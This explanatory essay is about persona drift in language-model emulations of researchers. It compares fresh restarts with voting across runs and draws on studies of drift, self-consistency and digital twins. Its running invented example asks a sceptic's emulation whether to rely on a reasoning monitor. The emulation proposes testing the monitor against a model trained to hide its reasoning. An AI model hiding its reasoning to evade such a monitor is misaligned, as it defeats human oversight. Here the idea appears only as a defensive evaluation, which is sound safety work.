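# Combining many fresh runs of an emulated researcher to reduce persona drift

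## Persona drift and the idea of running many copies

An emulated researcher is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that someone has prompted or trained to answer questions as a particular researcher would. The real person is called the original. The emulation can be simple. *DeepConnect* (2026), a tool for finding collaborators in other disciplines, gives the model GPT-5.1 a scientist's name, fields and paper abstracts, and users practice their questions on the emulation before they write to the real scientist. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a more elaborate version, which stores one scientist's papers in searchable pieces, adds summaries of how their thinking changed over time, and has a model map their concepts and habits of reasoning. That map goes into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any question.

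Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, want such emulations because good researchers are few and work slowly. *Project MIRI as a Service*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would ideally upload the minds of alignment researchers and run thousands of sped-up copies. Since nobody can do that, it suggests a "poor-man's version", which is to train the best available language model on everything a researcher has written. *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research* asks researchers to record their document histories, keystrokes, meetings and spoken commentary, in addition to their finished papers, so that later models can imitate how they work.

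*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also makes a safety argument for emulating humans. It argues that asking a model to predict what an AI system would write is dangerous because the predicted system may itself be unsafe, and that it is better to ask for useful human output, such as the results of people doing safety research. Other projects don't emulate a person at all. Chen, Wen and Kirchner study automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose training methods and data. Because the proposals are judged by benchmark scores, it doesn't matter whom the agents resemble. Emulation is worth using only when it matters whose judgement it is, for instance when a team wants to know what a particular sceptic would think of its plan.

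### A session that drifts

Ilse Brandt is an invented researcher who studies the supervision of AI systems and distrusts reassuring test results. A group at an AI company prompts a model with her papers and asks whether the company should rely on a new monitor, which is a model that reads another model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The reply sounds like her. The model answers no and describes the experiment she would want first, which is to train a model to hide its reasoning and see whether the monitor still catches it.

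As the session goes on, the group pastes in logs, asks for help with a chart, argues about the false-alarm rate and lets slip that everyone is keen on the monitor. At turn 40 somebody repeats the opening question. The reply still uses Brandt's favourite expressions, but it now recommends a staged rollout with continued evaluation, which is roughly what the model says when nobody asks it to be Brandt. Persona drift is this movement away from the assigned person as a run's context grows.

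Drift can be hard to tell from a legitimate change of mind. Forty turns of logs contain evidence that might have changed the real Brandt's mind too, so the fair comparison is with what she would conclude from the same material. A group that suspects drift can put the relevant logs into a one-page brief, start again from the starting prompt and repeat the question. If the answer is still no, the evidence probably did not cause the earlier change from no to yes.

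### Three parts of the distance from the original

A run is one session of the emulated researcher, from its starting prompt to its answer. A fresh start begins a run from the same starting prompt, with nothing carried over from earlier runs. Two fresh starts on the same question still rarely produce the same text, because the model picks each word partly at random. We call these differences run-to-run scatter. Constant error is a departure from the real researcher that appears in nearly every run, as much at the first turn as later. For example, Brandt may have changed her views after her last paper, or training may have left the model more polite about company plans than she is.

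For an answer on a numerical scale, the distance between the original and run $r$ at turn $t$ is then

$$d_r(t) = c + \delta(t) + \varepsilon_r(t)$$

where $c$ is the constant error, $\delta(t)$ is the drift (zero at the first turn) and $\varepsilon_r(t)$ is the scatter, which averages to zero over many runs. The terms carry signs, so drift could happen to cancel some of the constant error, though nobody should count on it. Nor does drift have to climb steadily with the turn. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that models in long coding sessions often left their usual assistant manner early on, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports much more drift in philosophical conversations about AI than in coding.

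Suppose the group asks Brandt's emulation for the probability that the monitor would catch a model trained to evade it. Brandt would say 30%. Fresh runs centre on 40%, runs at turn 40 centre on 52%, and single runs scatter around those centres with a standard deviation of 8 points. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What the group does | Centre of the answers | Standard deviation | Gap between centre and Brandt |
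|---|---|---|---|
| Asks one run at turn 40 | 52% | 8 points | 22 points |
| Averages 16 runs, each at turn 40 | 52% | 2 points | 22 points |
| Asks one fresh run | 40% | 8 points | 10 points |
| Averages 16 fresh runs | 40% | 2 points | 10 points |

Starting fresh reduces drift, and averaging reduces scatter. Averaging sixteen independent runs divides the scatter by four, the square root of sixteen. Neither method reduces the remaining 10 points, which are constant error, so a thousand fresh runs would only give a very precise 40%. The runs also have to stay short, because a fresh run that goes on for forty turns will drift like the one before it. With yes-or-no questions, the three kinds of error no longer literally add up, but they can still be told apart. Constant error then means that the most common answer at the first turn differs from the original researcher's.

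Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a similar split on ordinary test questions, dividing a model's error into bias (the error of its average answer) and variance (the spread around that average). They drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question of GPQA, a difficult science test, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. Drift that pushes every run the same way would count as bias, which is why averaging long runs does not remove it. The paper's headline statistic, the share of error that is variance, is a poorer guide. As *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out, the formula counts all of a question's error as variance when the most frequent answer is correct, so the share rises towards 1 as accuracy improves.

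The constant error looks large for emulated researchers. For *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026), Gu, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from the papers of 217 AI researchers. Each model received a researcher's papers on earlier topics and had to reason as that person would about a later topic the papers did not cover. Three doctoral students rated 100 outputs per model, one per researcher. They judged that the person's thinking had transferred successfully in 2% of the outputs from GPT-5.1 and in none from Qwen-3-235B. Most of the others either copied methods from the earlier papers or attempted the person's reasoning and failed.

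An automatic judge also scored how closely the outputs matched the reasoning in the real papers, on a five-point scale. GPT-5.1 scored 3.64 with no history, 3.62 with the right researcher's history and 3.49 with another researcher's. The right history beat the wrong one, but it brought the model no closer to the researcher's reasoning than no history did. The raters agreed only moderately with one another, and GPT-5.1 is a 2025 model. Still, long sessions did not cause these failures, and if one run in fifty succeeds, a majority vote will almost never select it.

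### Where the idea comes from

The idea of restarting copies came first, well before it could be applied to language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software copies of human brains that could do a person's work. Every copy of a saved emulation begins with the same motives and loyalties, but experience might change them. Shulman proposed letting each copy work for a short period and then replacing it with a fresh copy from the same saved state, "preventing ideological drift". For jobs too long for a copy to finish in peak condition, Shulman suggested taking a new snapshot once the copy had learned what the task required, and making the next copies from that.

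The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that relying on brief copies of a single version could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them afterwards. Emulated researchers face the same cost. A fresh run of Brandt has lost the forty turns of logs along with the drift, and the one-page brief is a crude stand-in for Shulman's second snapshot. (It had better not be a brief that the drifted run wrote.)

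The comparison with brain emulation is imperfect because restarting from a prompt restores only someone's description of a person. A faithful emulation is, by assumption, the person at the moment of saving, so going back to the saved state restores that person. Shulman's copies also took turns at the work instead of voting.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting over samples to language models. Its method, self-consistency, samples several answers from one model, each with its reasoning written out, and keeps the most frequent answer. With 40 samples per question, it raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The models tested are long obsolete, but the method still assumes that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often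 than wrong ones do. Voting adds nothing when a model has no correct line of reasoning to find. For example, the smaller UL2-20B scored 0.0% at joining the last letters of four words, both with a single answer and with voting.

Self-consistency favours the answer that the model produces most often for a given prompt. In mathematics, the runs should agree on the true answer. Runs of an emulated researcher should instead agree on what the original researcher would say, including any odd opinions, and self-consistency has no mechanism that pulls them towards one person's odd opinions.

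Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported an early measurement of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. They set two copies of a chatbot talking to each other, each with its own instruction, such as always to reply in French. At each round they replaced the other speaker's message with a test question, and a short program scored how well the reply followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations with Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B, the chatbot drifted significantly within eight rounds and gradually adopted the other speaker's instruction. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention decay, in which the model gives a smaller share of its attention to the opening instructions with each new turn. Their measurements showed that drift and attention decay occurred together, but not that one caused the other.

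Replying in French is very different from maintaining Brandt's scepticism, and much easier to score. But drift is not limited to the models of 2024. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) still had to deal with it in 28-turn conversations with models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

### The procedure, and what it has to show

Shulman's restarts and the vote over samples fit together into one procedure.

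1. Fix the target. Should the answer match what the original thinks today, what they thought at the time of their last paper, or what they would think after reading some new evidence? Write the starting prompt accordingly and then leave it alone. A system like *MirrorMind*, which revises its picture of the scientist as new material arrives, has to stay frozen, or later runs will begin from a different state than earlier ones.
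2. Restart for every run, with the same prompt, the same question and the same brief. No run should see another run's answer.
3. Choose the number of runs before looking at any answers. Somebody who keeps sampling until the tally looks right has chosen the result.
4. Combine the answers or select one. Votes suit a short list of possible answers and averages suit numbers. Selection uses a judge or a score to pick a single run's answer, which is often more practical when the answers are essays. In a long piece of research it is also possible to vote at every step, as in Paul Christiano's proposal of reliability amplification.
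5. Test the result against the original, on questions that the prompt does not already answer. A commenter on *Project MIRI as a Service* suggested comparing the emulation's answers with the researcher's own and having the researcher rate how good a substitute it is. The default answer belongs in the comparison too.

Nobody seems to have published a test of all five steps on a named researcher. The closest evidence comes from studies of emulated voters, executives, experts and scholars, and from the mathematics of voting.

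The test in the fifth step has to establish whether the combined answer is the person's own or a default that has replaced it. In the earlier question about the monitor, Brandt's own answer is no. If the group makes sixteen fresh runs, and eleven answer no while five answer with the staged rollout, the vote gives her answer and discards five lapses. If the counts are reversed, the vote gives the staged rollout, which is the default answer, and discards the five runs that had her right. A single run picked at random would have given her view nearly one time in three, and the vote removes that chance. Both tallies are eleven to five, so a group that does not know Brandt's answer cannot tell from the count which case it is in.

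## What the combined answer should match, and how to test it

To interpret a vote of eleven to five, the group needs to know Brandt's own answer, but she may not have one fixed answer. She might answer differently on Tuesday and on Friday, or change her mind after an afternoon with the logs. She might also be wrong. Fidelity is the probability that a run gives the answer the original researcher would give, so the group has to define "would give" before it can score anything.

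### Four possible targets

Suppose the company has time for only one check of its monitor before launch and asks Brandt which of four to run. The evasion test, which she asked for earlier, uses a model trained to hide its reasoning. A false-alarm audit counts how often the monitor flags harmless work. A transfer test tries the monitor on a different family of models. A logging check confirms that the monitor receives all the reasoning it is supposed to read.

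If somebody asked Brandt what to run on many separate days, with no new information, she would pick the evasion test on 60% of them, the false-alarm audit on 30% and the transfer test on 10%. Last Tuesday she had just reviewed a paper about false alarms, and she picked the audit. If she spent an afternoon with the logs, she would notice that the company tuned the monitor on the same model the monitor now supervises, and she would choose the transfer test. The monitor also has an engineering fault that cuts off long reasoning halfway through, so the logging check would have prevented the most harm, but she never considered it.

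| Target | Answer in this example | How to find it out |
|---|---|---|
| What she says on a given day | False-alarm audit (last Tuesday) | Ask her once |
| What she says most often | Evasion test | Ask her repeatedly, with long gaps |
| What she says after reflection | Transfer test | Give her the logs and an afternoon, then ask |
| The correct answer | Logging check | Run all four checks |

A vote over fresh runs suits a group that wants Brandt's most frequent answer, provided that the emulation's most frequent answer is the same as hers. A team rehearsing for tomorrow's meeting with her would want to know that there is a 30% chance she will bring up false alarms. A vote discards that information, so the team should look at the share of runs that give each answer instead.

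Brandt's considered answer is harder to reach. Each run would need the logs and room to reason about them, because combining sixteen hasty answers doesn't produce a considered one. She may also not have a single considered answer, since she could reach a different one if she talked to the engineers before reading the logs. A group that only wants the correct answer doesn't particularly need Brandt, and should check whether the model does better without emulating her.

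When an emulation stands in for a researcher's judgement, the most practical target is her most frequent answer. Using it doesn't require anyone to specify how much reflection is enough, and she can supply the evidence by answering the same questions twice.

### How consistent the original is

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with 1,052 US adults. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and the figures here come from its 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments.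 About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. On the 150 survey questions compared, their second answers matched their first 79.5% of the time.

The emulations had to predict the first set of answers without seeing them. With only a person's demographic details, such as age, race and party, the model was right on 60.4% of the questions. With the interview transcript it reached 69.4%, and with the transcript plus the person's other survey answers 72.8%. Park and colleagues also divided the model's score for each person by that person's own consistency, which gives 0.77, 0.88 and 0.92. This correction is sensible because an emulation that misses 27% of someone's answers should be compared with the person, who misses about 20% of their own.

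The ratio can make the emulation look more accurate than it is, though. Giving everybody the sample's most common answer, without using any information about the individual, was right 59.3% of the time, and 59.3 divided by 79.5 is already 0.75. A ratio of 0.77 is therefore barely better than that baseline. On the personality questionnaire, the emulation's raw correlation with people's trait scores was 0.86 and people's correlation with themselves was 0.95, yet the ratio came out at 1.00, presumably because dividing person by person lets a few people with unstable answers raise the average. Reporting the raw score, the retest score and a trivial baseline side by side is safer.

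Retest agreement is not a strict ceiling either. If a person gives answer $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently on each occasion, then two of their own answers agree with probability $\sum_j p_j^2$. A predictor that always names their favourite agrees with them with probability $\max_j p_j$, which is never smaller. For Brandt and the four checks,

$$\sum_j p_j^2 = 0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46, \qquad \max_j p_j = 0.6$$

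An emulation that varied its answers exactly as she does would match her on 46% of days, and one that always answered "evasion test" would match her on 60%. Scoring by agreement therefore gives a higher score to an emulation that is steadier than the person, and a good vote could push the ratio above 1.

Memory has the opposite effect, because people who remember what they said two weeks ago repeat it, which raises their consistency and makes the benchmark harder to reach. Park and colleagues compared 131 of their questions with reliability estimates from earlier panels of the same survey, whose waves were two years apart. The two-week correlations averaged 0.81, and the earlier reliability estimates averaged 0.73. Researchers would probably repeat themselves even more, at least on questions where they have taken a public position.

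The emulations were far more consistent than the people. When Park and colleagues ran them a second time for 200 participants, the two runs gave the same survey answer 95% to 96% of the time, while the participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time. So the variation between runs doesn't reproduce the person's own inconsistency, and it is too small for voting across runs to help much. Two runs of the best emulation disagree on about one question in twenty, but each run gets more than one in four wrong, so most of the errors recur from run to run. Survey questions with a few fixed options may be an extreme case. Reruns agreed only 77% to 78% of the time on the questions from the five experiments, and essays surely vary more.

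### Averages that beat the person

Psychologists have known for decades that removing inconsistency from people's judgements can make those judgements more accurate. Vul and Pashler (2008; registered replication by Steegen et al., 2014) asked people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked without warning for a second guess, which half the participants gave immediately and half gave three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a stranger's guess would have, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much. The delay probably helped because people had forgotten their first answer and made somewhat different mistakes.

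If someone guesses 20% and later 44%, the average of 32% may well be closer to the truth, but the person never gave that answer.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, went further and replaced the judges with formulas. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated, from personality-test profiles, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 test scores, without using the patients' real diagnoses. Even so, the formulas' predictions correlated with those diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists' own ratings did, 0.31 against 0.28 on average. The advantage persisted when Goldberg fitted the formulas on a small set of cases and compared them with the psychologists on new ones.

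An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work accounts for the result. Write $r_a$ for the judge's correlation with the diagnoses and $r_m$ for the formula's. Then

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_m = G R_e$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the best possible linear formula predicts the diagnoses (0.46), and $R_s$ is how well the judge's formula predicts the judge (0.77 on average). $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions (0.68). $C$ is the correlation between what the formulas leave unexplained in the judge's ratings and in the diagnoses (0.08). The judge's formula has a correlation of 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31, with the diagnoses. Because the judge departs from the formula, the first term for the judge is only 0.24, and the second term adds about 0.05. Replacing the judge with the formula therefore gains 0.07 and loses 0.05.

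The lost 0.05 matters to anyone who wants to emulate a researcher. It comes from things the psychologists saw in the profiles that no weighted sum of the scores could express, and they were partly right about them. Goldberg's method cannot separate these insights from the effects of fatigue, so it discards both. If Brandt is worth consulting because she notices odd cases, smoothing her answers may remove those observations.

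Averaging over people had a similar effect. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. Fitting a formula to the mean ratings did not improve on this (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The mean beat the typical psychologist but not the best one, who scored 0.39. Robyn Dawes later argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that whenever someone has to predict a number from other numbers, even formulas with crude weights, including weights copied from a judge, do better than clinical intuition.

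A vote over runs removes inconsistency, as Goldberg's formula did, but the inconsistency it removes is the language model's, not Brandt's. Goldberg fitted each formula to hundreds of ratings by a single psychologist, so any regularity it captured was that psychologist's. The regularity left after a vote may be Brandt's or the model's. In either case, the combined answer can become more accurate while moving further from what Brandt would say, so a gain in accuracy is not evidence of a gain in fidelity. On questions that later events settle, such as whether the monitor catches a particular attack, a group should keep two scores, one against the outcome and one against Brandt's prediction.

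### Default answers and distinctive questions

Even a trivial guess can often agree with the original. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four language models against a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On US attitudes, the models at best tied with the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The models knew only the respondents' demographics, so these results don't show how well an emulation that has read someone's collected papers would do. They do show that a score such as "right 70% of the time" can't be interpreted without knowing how often a trivial guess is right.

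For an emulated researcher, the trivial guess is the default answer, which the same model gives without a persona. A distinctive question is one on which the original's answer differs from the default answer. It also helps to have two or three of Brandt's colleagues answer the test questions. If the emulation's answers match hers no better than her colleagues' do, it has probably learned the views of her field.

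Park and colleagues obtained default answers by running the same prompt 200 times without any information about a person. All 200 runs agreed on 83% of the questions. The emulation that had only demographics matched the default answer 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, it matched the default 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

The published percentages also allow a rough split by type of question. People gave the default answer about 57% of the time, so around 43% of their answers were distinctive. The richer emulation departed from the default on 36% of questions, and 67% of those departures matched the person. Those matches account for 24 of its 73 percentage points of agreement, and the other 49 came from questions on which both the person and the emulation gave the default answer. The same arithmetic works for the demographic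 emulation, which matched the person in 49% of its departures.

| What the emulation received | All questions | Person gave the default answer | Distinctive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 61% | about 86% | about 28% |
| Interview and survey answers | 73% | about 86% | about 56% |

Two hours of interview and many survey answers made no visible difference on questions where the person agreed with the default. The whole improvement came from the distinctive questions, where accuracy doubled, but the overall score rose by only 12 points. A method could likewise make the distinctive answers worse while improving the others, without the damage showing in the overall score.

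Overall tallies are worse still. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling simulated answers at random among the people they imitate would leave every average unchanged but remove all information about individuals. The digital twins they examined, models prompted with hundreds of one person's answers, reproduced average effects but gave little indication of who departed from the average. With a single researcher, the same problem arises across questions. Brandt might reject 60% of the proposals that people show her, and an emulation might also reject 60%, but different ones, so the comparison has to go question by question.

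### One run against many on the same questions

The test questions need a short list of possible answers, and it is hard to exclude every question that the starting prompt already answers. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. The interview transcripts still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Inferring an answer is fair, because an emulation is meant to work out what someone would say, but copying one from the prompt inflates the score. When the prompt contains a researcher's whole published record, the questions that best avoid this problem are about papers and events newer than both the prompt's contents and the model's training data.

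Suppose Brandt answers 250 such questions, then answers them again two weeks later without seeing any emulated answers in between. She gives the same answer both times on 200 of them, which makes her about as consistent as Park's participants were. The main test uses only those 200, because a single careless answer can make a question look distinctive when it isn't, and the emulation would then lose points for failing to predict a mistake.

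The other 50 questions are still useful to a group that cares about her answer on a given day. The group can treat the share of runs that gave each answer as a forecast, such as 70% evasion test and 30% audit, and score it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Park and colleagues similarly asked their emulations to state a probability for every option. On a scale where 0 is no better than using the sample's overall percentages as the forecast and 1 is perfect, the emulation with interviews and surveys scored 0.28 and the demographic one scored 0.03.

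For each of the 200 stable questions, the group collects the default answer, the answer from one fresh run chosen in advance, and the majority answer from K other fresh runs, say sixteen. It then counts the questions that voting corrects (the single run was wrong and the vote is right) and those it spoils (the single run was right and the vote is wrong). The results below are invented.

| Questions | Number | One run right | Vote right | Corrected | Spoiled |
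|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt agrees with the default | 140 | 112 (80%) | 129 (92%) | 18 | 1 |
| Distinctive | 60 | 18 (30%) | 13 (22%) | 2 | 7 |
| All | 200 | 130 (65%) | 142 (71%) | 20 | 8 |

Voting corrects 20 answers and spoils 8, a net gain of 12 questions or 6 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain the gain, the group can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 172 questions where the single run and the vote were both right or both wrong. If voting made no difference, each of the remaining 28 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly 1 to 11 points. An unpaired test, which treats 65% and 71% as scores from two unrelated sets of questions, would have given a probability of about 20%, and the group would have missed the improvement.

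The group's gain in agreement with Brandt is statistically significant, but the vote made the emulation a worse guide to her on the questions where she disagrees with the default. Accuracy on those questions fell from 30% to 22%, and 7 of the 8 spoiled answers are distinctive. The improvement came almost entirely from questions that the group could have answered by asking the model with no persona. The default answer is right on all 140 of those by definition, so it scores 70% on the full set, one point below the vote.

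The overall gain also depends on the mix of questions. Voting gained 12 points on questions where Brandt agreed with the default and lost 8 on distinctive questions, where she did not. If half the questions had been distinctive, the net gain would have been about 2 points, and at around 60% it would have been zero. A tester can therefore make voting look good or bad by choosing the questions. Real use probably has more distinctive questions than this test, since people mostly consult a sceptic when they expect her to disagree.

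The harm is less certain than the gain because only 9 distinctive answers changed. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 2 would occur by chance 18% of the time, so the group can't yet conclude that voting hurts on distinctive questions. There is stronger evidence that voting affects the two kinds of question differently, because if the 8 spoiled answers had fallen at random among the 28 that changed, the chance of at least 7 being among the 9 distinctive ones would be about 1 in 4,500.

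Detecting a loss of this size with 80% power would take about 150 distinctive questions. At the proportion of distinctive questions in the example, Brandt would have to answer more than 600 questions, twice. A quicker way is to collect the default answers first and have someone who knows her work pick out the questions where she is likely to disagree with them. The sample would then have a much higher share of distinctive questions than usual, so the group should report results for the two kinds separately or reweight them before giving an overall figure.

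Ten questions about the same monitor are not independent evidence, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole topics. When answers lie on a scale, exact matching is too strict, and the scoring rule should give partial credit for near misses. For Brandt, "launch after an evasion test" is much closer to "do not launch" than "launch now" is. The rule should be set before anyone sees the results. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparisons with partial-credit measures and found that the models still had no advantage over the simple baselines.

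## What a fresh start removes before any vote

The test on Brandt's 200 stable questions compared one fresh run with a vote among sixteen. A group that moves from a single long session to the full procedure both restarts the researcher and combines runs. If its answers improve, the group may attribute to the vote an improvement that came from the restart. To separate the two effects, it can score four arrangements on the same questions: one long session, several long sessions combined, one fresh run, and several fresh runs combined.

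### Twenty-five long runs against one short one

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to estimate all four for a simple kind of persona. The researchers told seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to be an adult with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, using three wordings of each description. In the first experiment, the models described a typical workday in a single reply, with 50 independent runs of each combination. In the second, with 20 runs of each combination, the persona talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner that only asked simple follow-up questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a self-report symptom questionnaire, and three language models rated the conversation so far on its observer version. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36.

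Fresh runs resembled one another. For the high-symptom persona, observers' ratings of a single model's workday stories had a standard deviation of only 1.3 to 2.6 points. But in the long conversations, that persona's average rating fell from 17.5 at turn 6 to 15.3 at turn 12 and 14.0 at turn 18, while the standard deviation grew from 2.49 to 3.87.

Suppose a group wants the persona as it was at turn 6 but averages 25 conversations at turn 18. The standard error of that average is 3.87 divided by 5, or about 0.8 points. The average is still 3.5 points too low. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the turn-6 average for each arrangement, assuming independent runs.

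| Arrangement | Typical distance from the turn-6 average |
|---|---|
| One run at turn 18 | 5.2 points |
| Average of 25 runs at turn 18 | 3.6 points |
| One run at turn 6 | 2.5 points |
| Average of 25 runs at turn 6 | 0.5 points |

One short run comes closer to the turn-6 average than the average of 25 long runs does, and it uses about a seventy-fifth of the turns. Because the turn-6 average is the target, this comparison leaves out constant error. The standard deviations pool seven models and three wordings, but the ranking differs between models. Averaging long runs beats a single short run only when the drift is smaller than the scatter of short runs. GPT-5.1 fell 5.5 points, and averaging 25 of its long runs leaves nearly all of that drift, while one short run is typically 2.0 points from the target. Gemini 3 Pro fell only 1.3 points, so the average of 25 of its long runs would typically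 be closer to the target (1.4 points away) than one short run (1.8 points).

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the ratings could have fallen for other reasons. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave the persona less occasion to seem distracted, the bland partner may have discouraged that behavior, or the raters may have judged a long transcript differently from a short one. The last explanation now looks weak, because the average score still fell when Leins and colleagues, from the same group, had judges rate only the latest four turns. It dropped from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale over 28 turns. Rating the whole transcript may have hidden part of the fall in the earlier study, because the raters at turn 18 could still see the vivid opening. A change of topic could still explain the fall in both studies. A group working with Brandt's emulation can avoid that problem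 by asking exactly the same question at turn 1 and turn 40.

The models' self-ratings did not fall. The high-symptom persona scored itself 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18. Self-description is therefore a poor check for drift. If somebody asks Brandt's emulation at turn 40 whether it still distrusts reassuring test results, it can take the right answer from the starting prompt, which is still in its context, but it may recommend the staged rollout anyway.

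### Where long runs end up

Averaging does so little for long runs because they tend to drift in the same direction. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user either interviewed the character about itself or made ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added the same test questions after each cut, so they could compare answers after histories of different lengths.

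As the histories grew, the models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards the scores the same models got with no character assigned. The researchers also used a program to find combinations of words that distinguished the character's answers from the model's ordinary ones, and it found 41% fewer by the last round. None of the conversations came near the longest text the models could read. The drift was smaller in larger models but still occurred in the largest.

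All of these answers came from models set to temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next word every time. Random sampling therefore played almost no part in the fading. Repeating a test question after the same history would have produced nearly the same answer each time, so a vote over those answers would have changed almost nothing.

In-character consistency and style faded faster when users made ordinary requests than when they interviewed the character. Work on a monitor consists of ordinary requests, so a group using an emulated researcher should expect the faster fading. A group that judges Brandt's emulation by how useful its replies are could also mistake drift for improvement. At the start, the models answered general instructions worse when playing a character than when not, and in the interviews those answers improved as the character faded.

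A model with no assigned persona can also drift away from its default. *The Assistant Axis* measures this drift in three open models by comparing their internal activity with the pattern they show as an ordinary assistant. The models left their usual range in therapy-like conversations and in conversations about the nature of AI. The paper also places "researcher" among the roles closest to the ordinary assistant, and models given such roles typically still identified themselves as an AI. A drift from Brandt to the default may therefore change her manner very little, even when it reverses her advice.

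The study also points to a limit on what a restart can remove. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this measure, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. This suggests that a fresh run that receives the same message will be displaced too. Suppose a colleague asks the emulation how it feels to be an imitation of Brandt, and the reply turns mystical. Repeating the question in a fresh run will probably bring the same reply, so this is constant error and not drift.

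Random differences between long runs may not send them in opposite directions. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. The conversations began close together, then each model's moved towards its own region. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the conversations ended in comparable regions. When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other, though not equally far. Sixteen long sessions with sixteen different colleagues might therefore drift in more varied directions than sixteen with the same colleague, but their average would not necessarily match Brandt.

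### Accuracy over several turns

A fresh start can also make the model more competent. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models usually solve when they get all the information at once, and revealed the information in pieces. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then mentions over the next turns how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from about 90% to 65%.

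The researchers ran each task ten times per condition and split the loss into two parts. Aptitude, the 90th-percentile score, is roughly what a model achieves in its best runs, and it fell by 16%. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. In conversation, the best and worst runs of the same task were about 50 points apart, and a gap of about 30 points remained with the temperature set to 0. Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then held on to it.

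Unlike the fading of a persona, the loss is therefore partly variation between runs. A vote over long runs could recover some of it, but a fresh start recovers more. The researchers compared five ways of giving two OpenAI models the same information, on coding, database, mathematics and tool-use tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One message, original wording | 93.0% | 86.8% |
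| One message listing all the pieces | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per turn, each turn repeating the earlier pieces | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| One piece per turn, then a last message listing them all | 76.6% | 66.5% |

The second and last rows separate the benefit of restating the facts from the benefit of removing the earlier conversation. Restating everything at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's score by 17.5 points, and giving it the same list without the conversation raised it by another 14.3. For GPT-4o-mini the two gains were 16.1 and 17.9 points. Restating the facts therefore helps less than restarting with them, because a model that has all the facts still does worse when it can also see its own earlier attempts.

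As a rough calculation, if every task had the same 59.1% chance of success in a long run and all wrong answers to a task were the same, a majority vote of 25 independent long runs would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 90.9% for one fresh run given the full list. The vote would do better if the wrong answers differed, and worse if the failures were concentrated in tasks that long runs nearly always get wrong.

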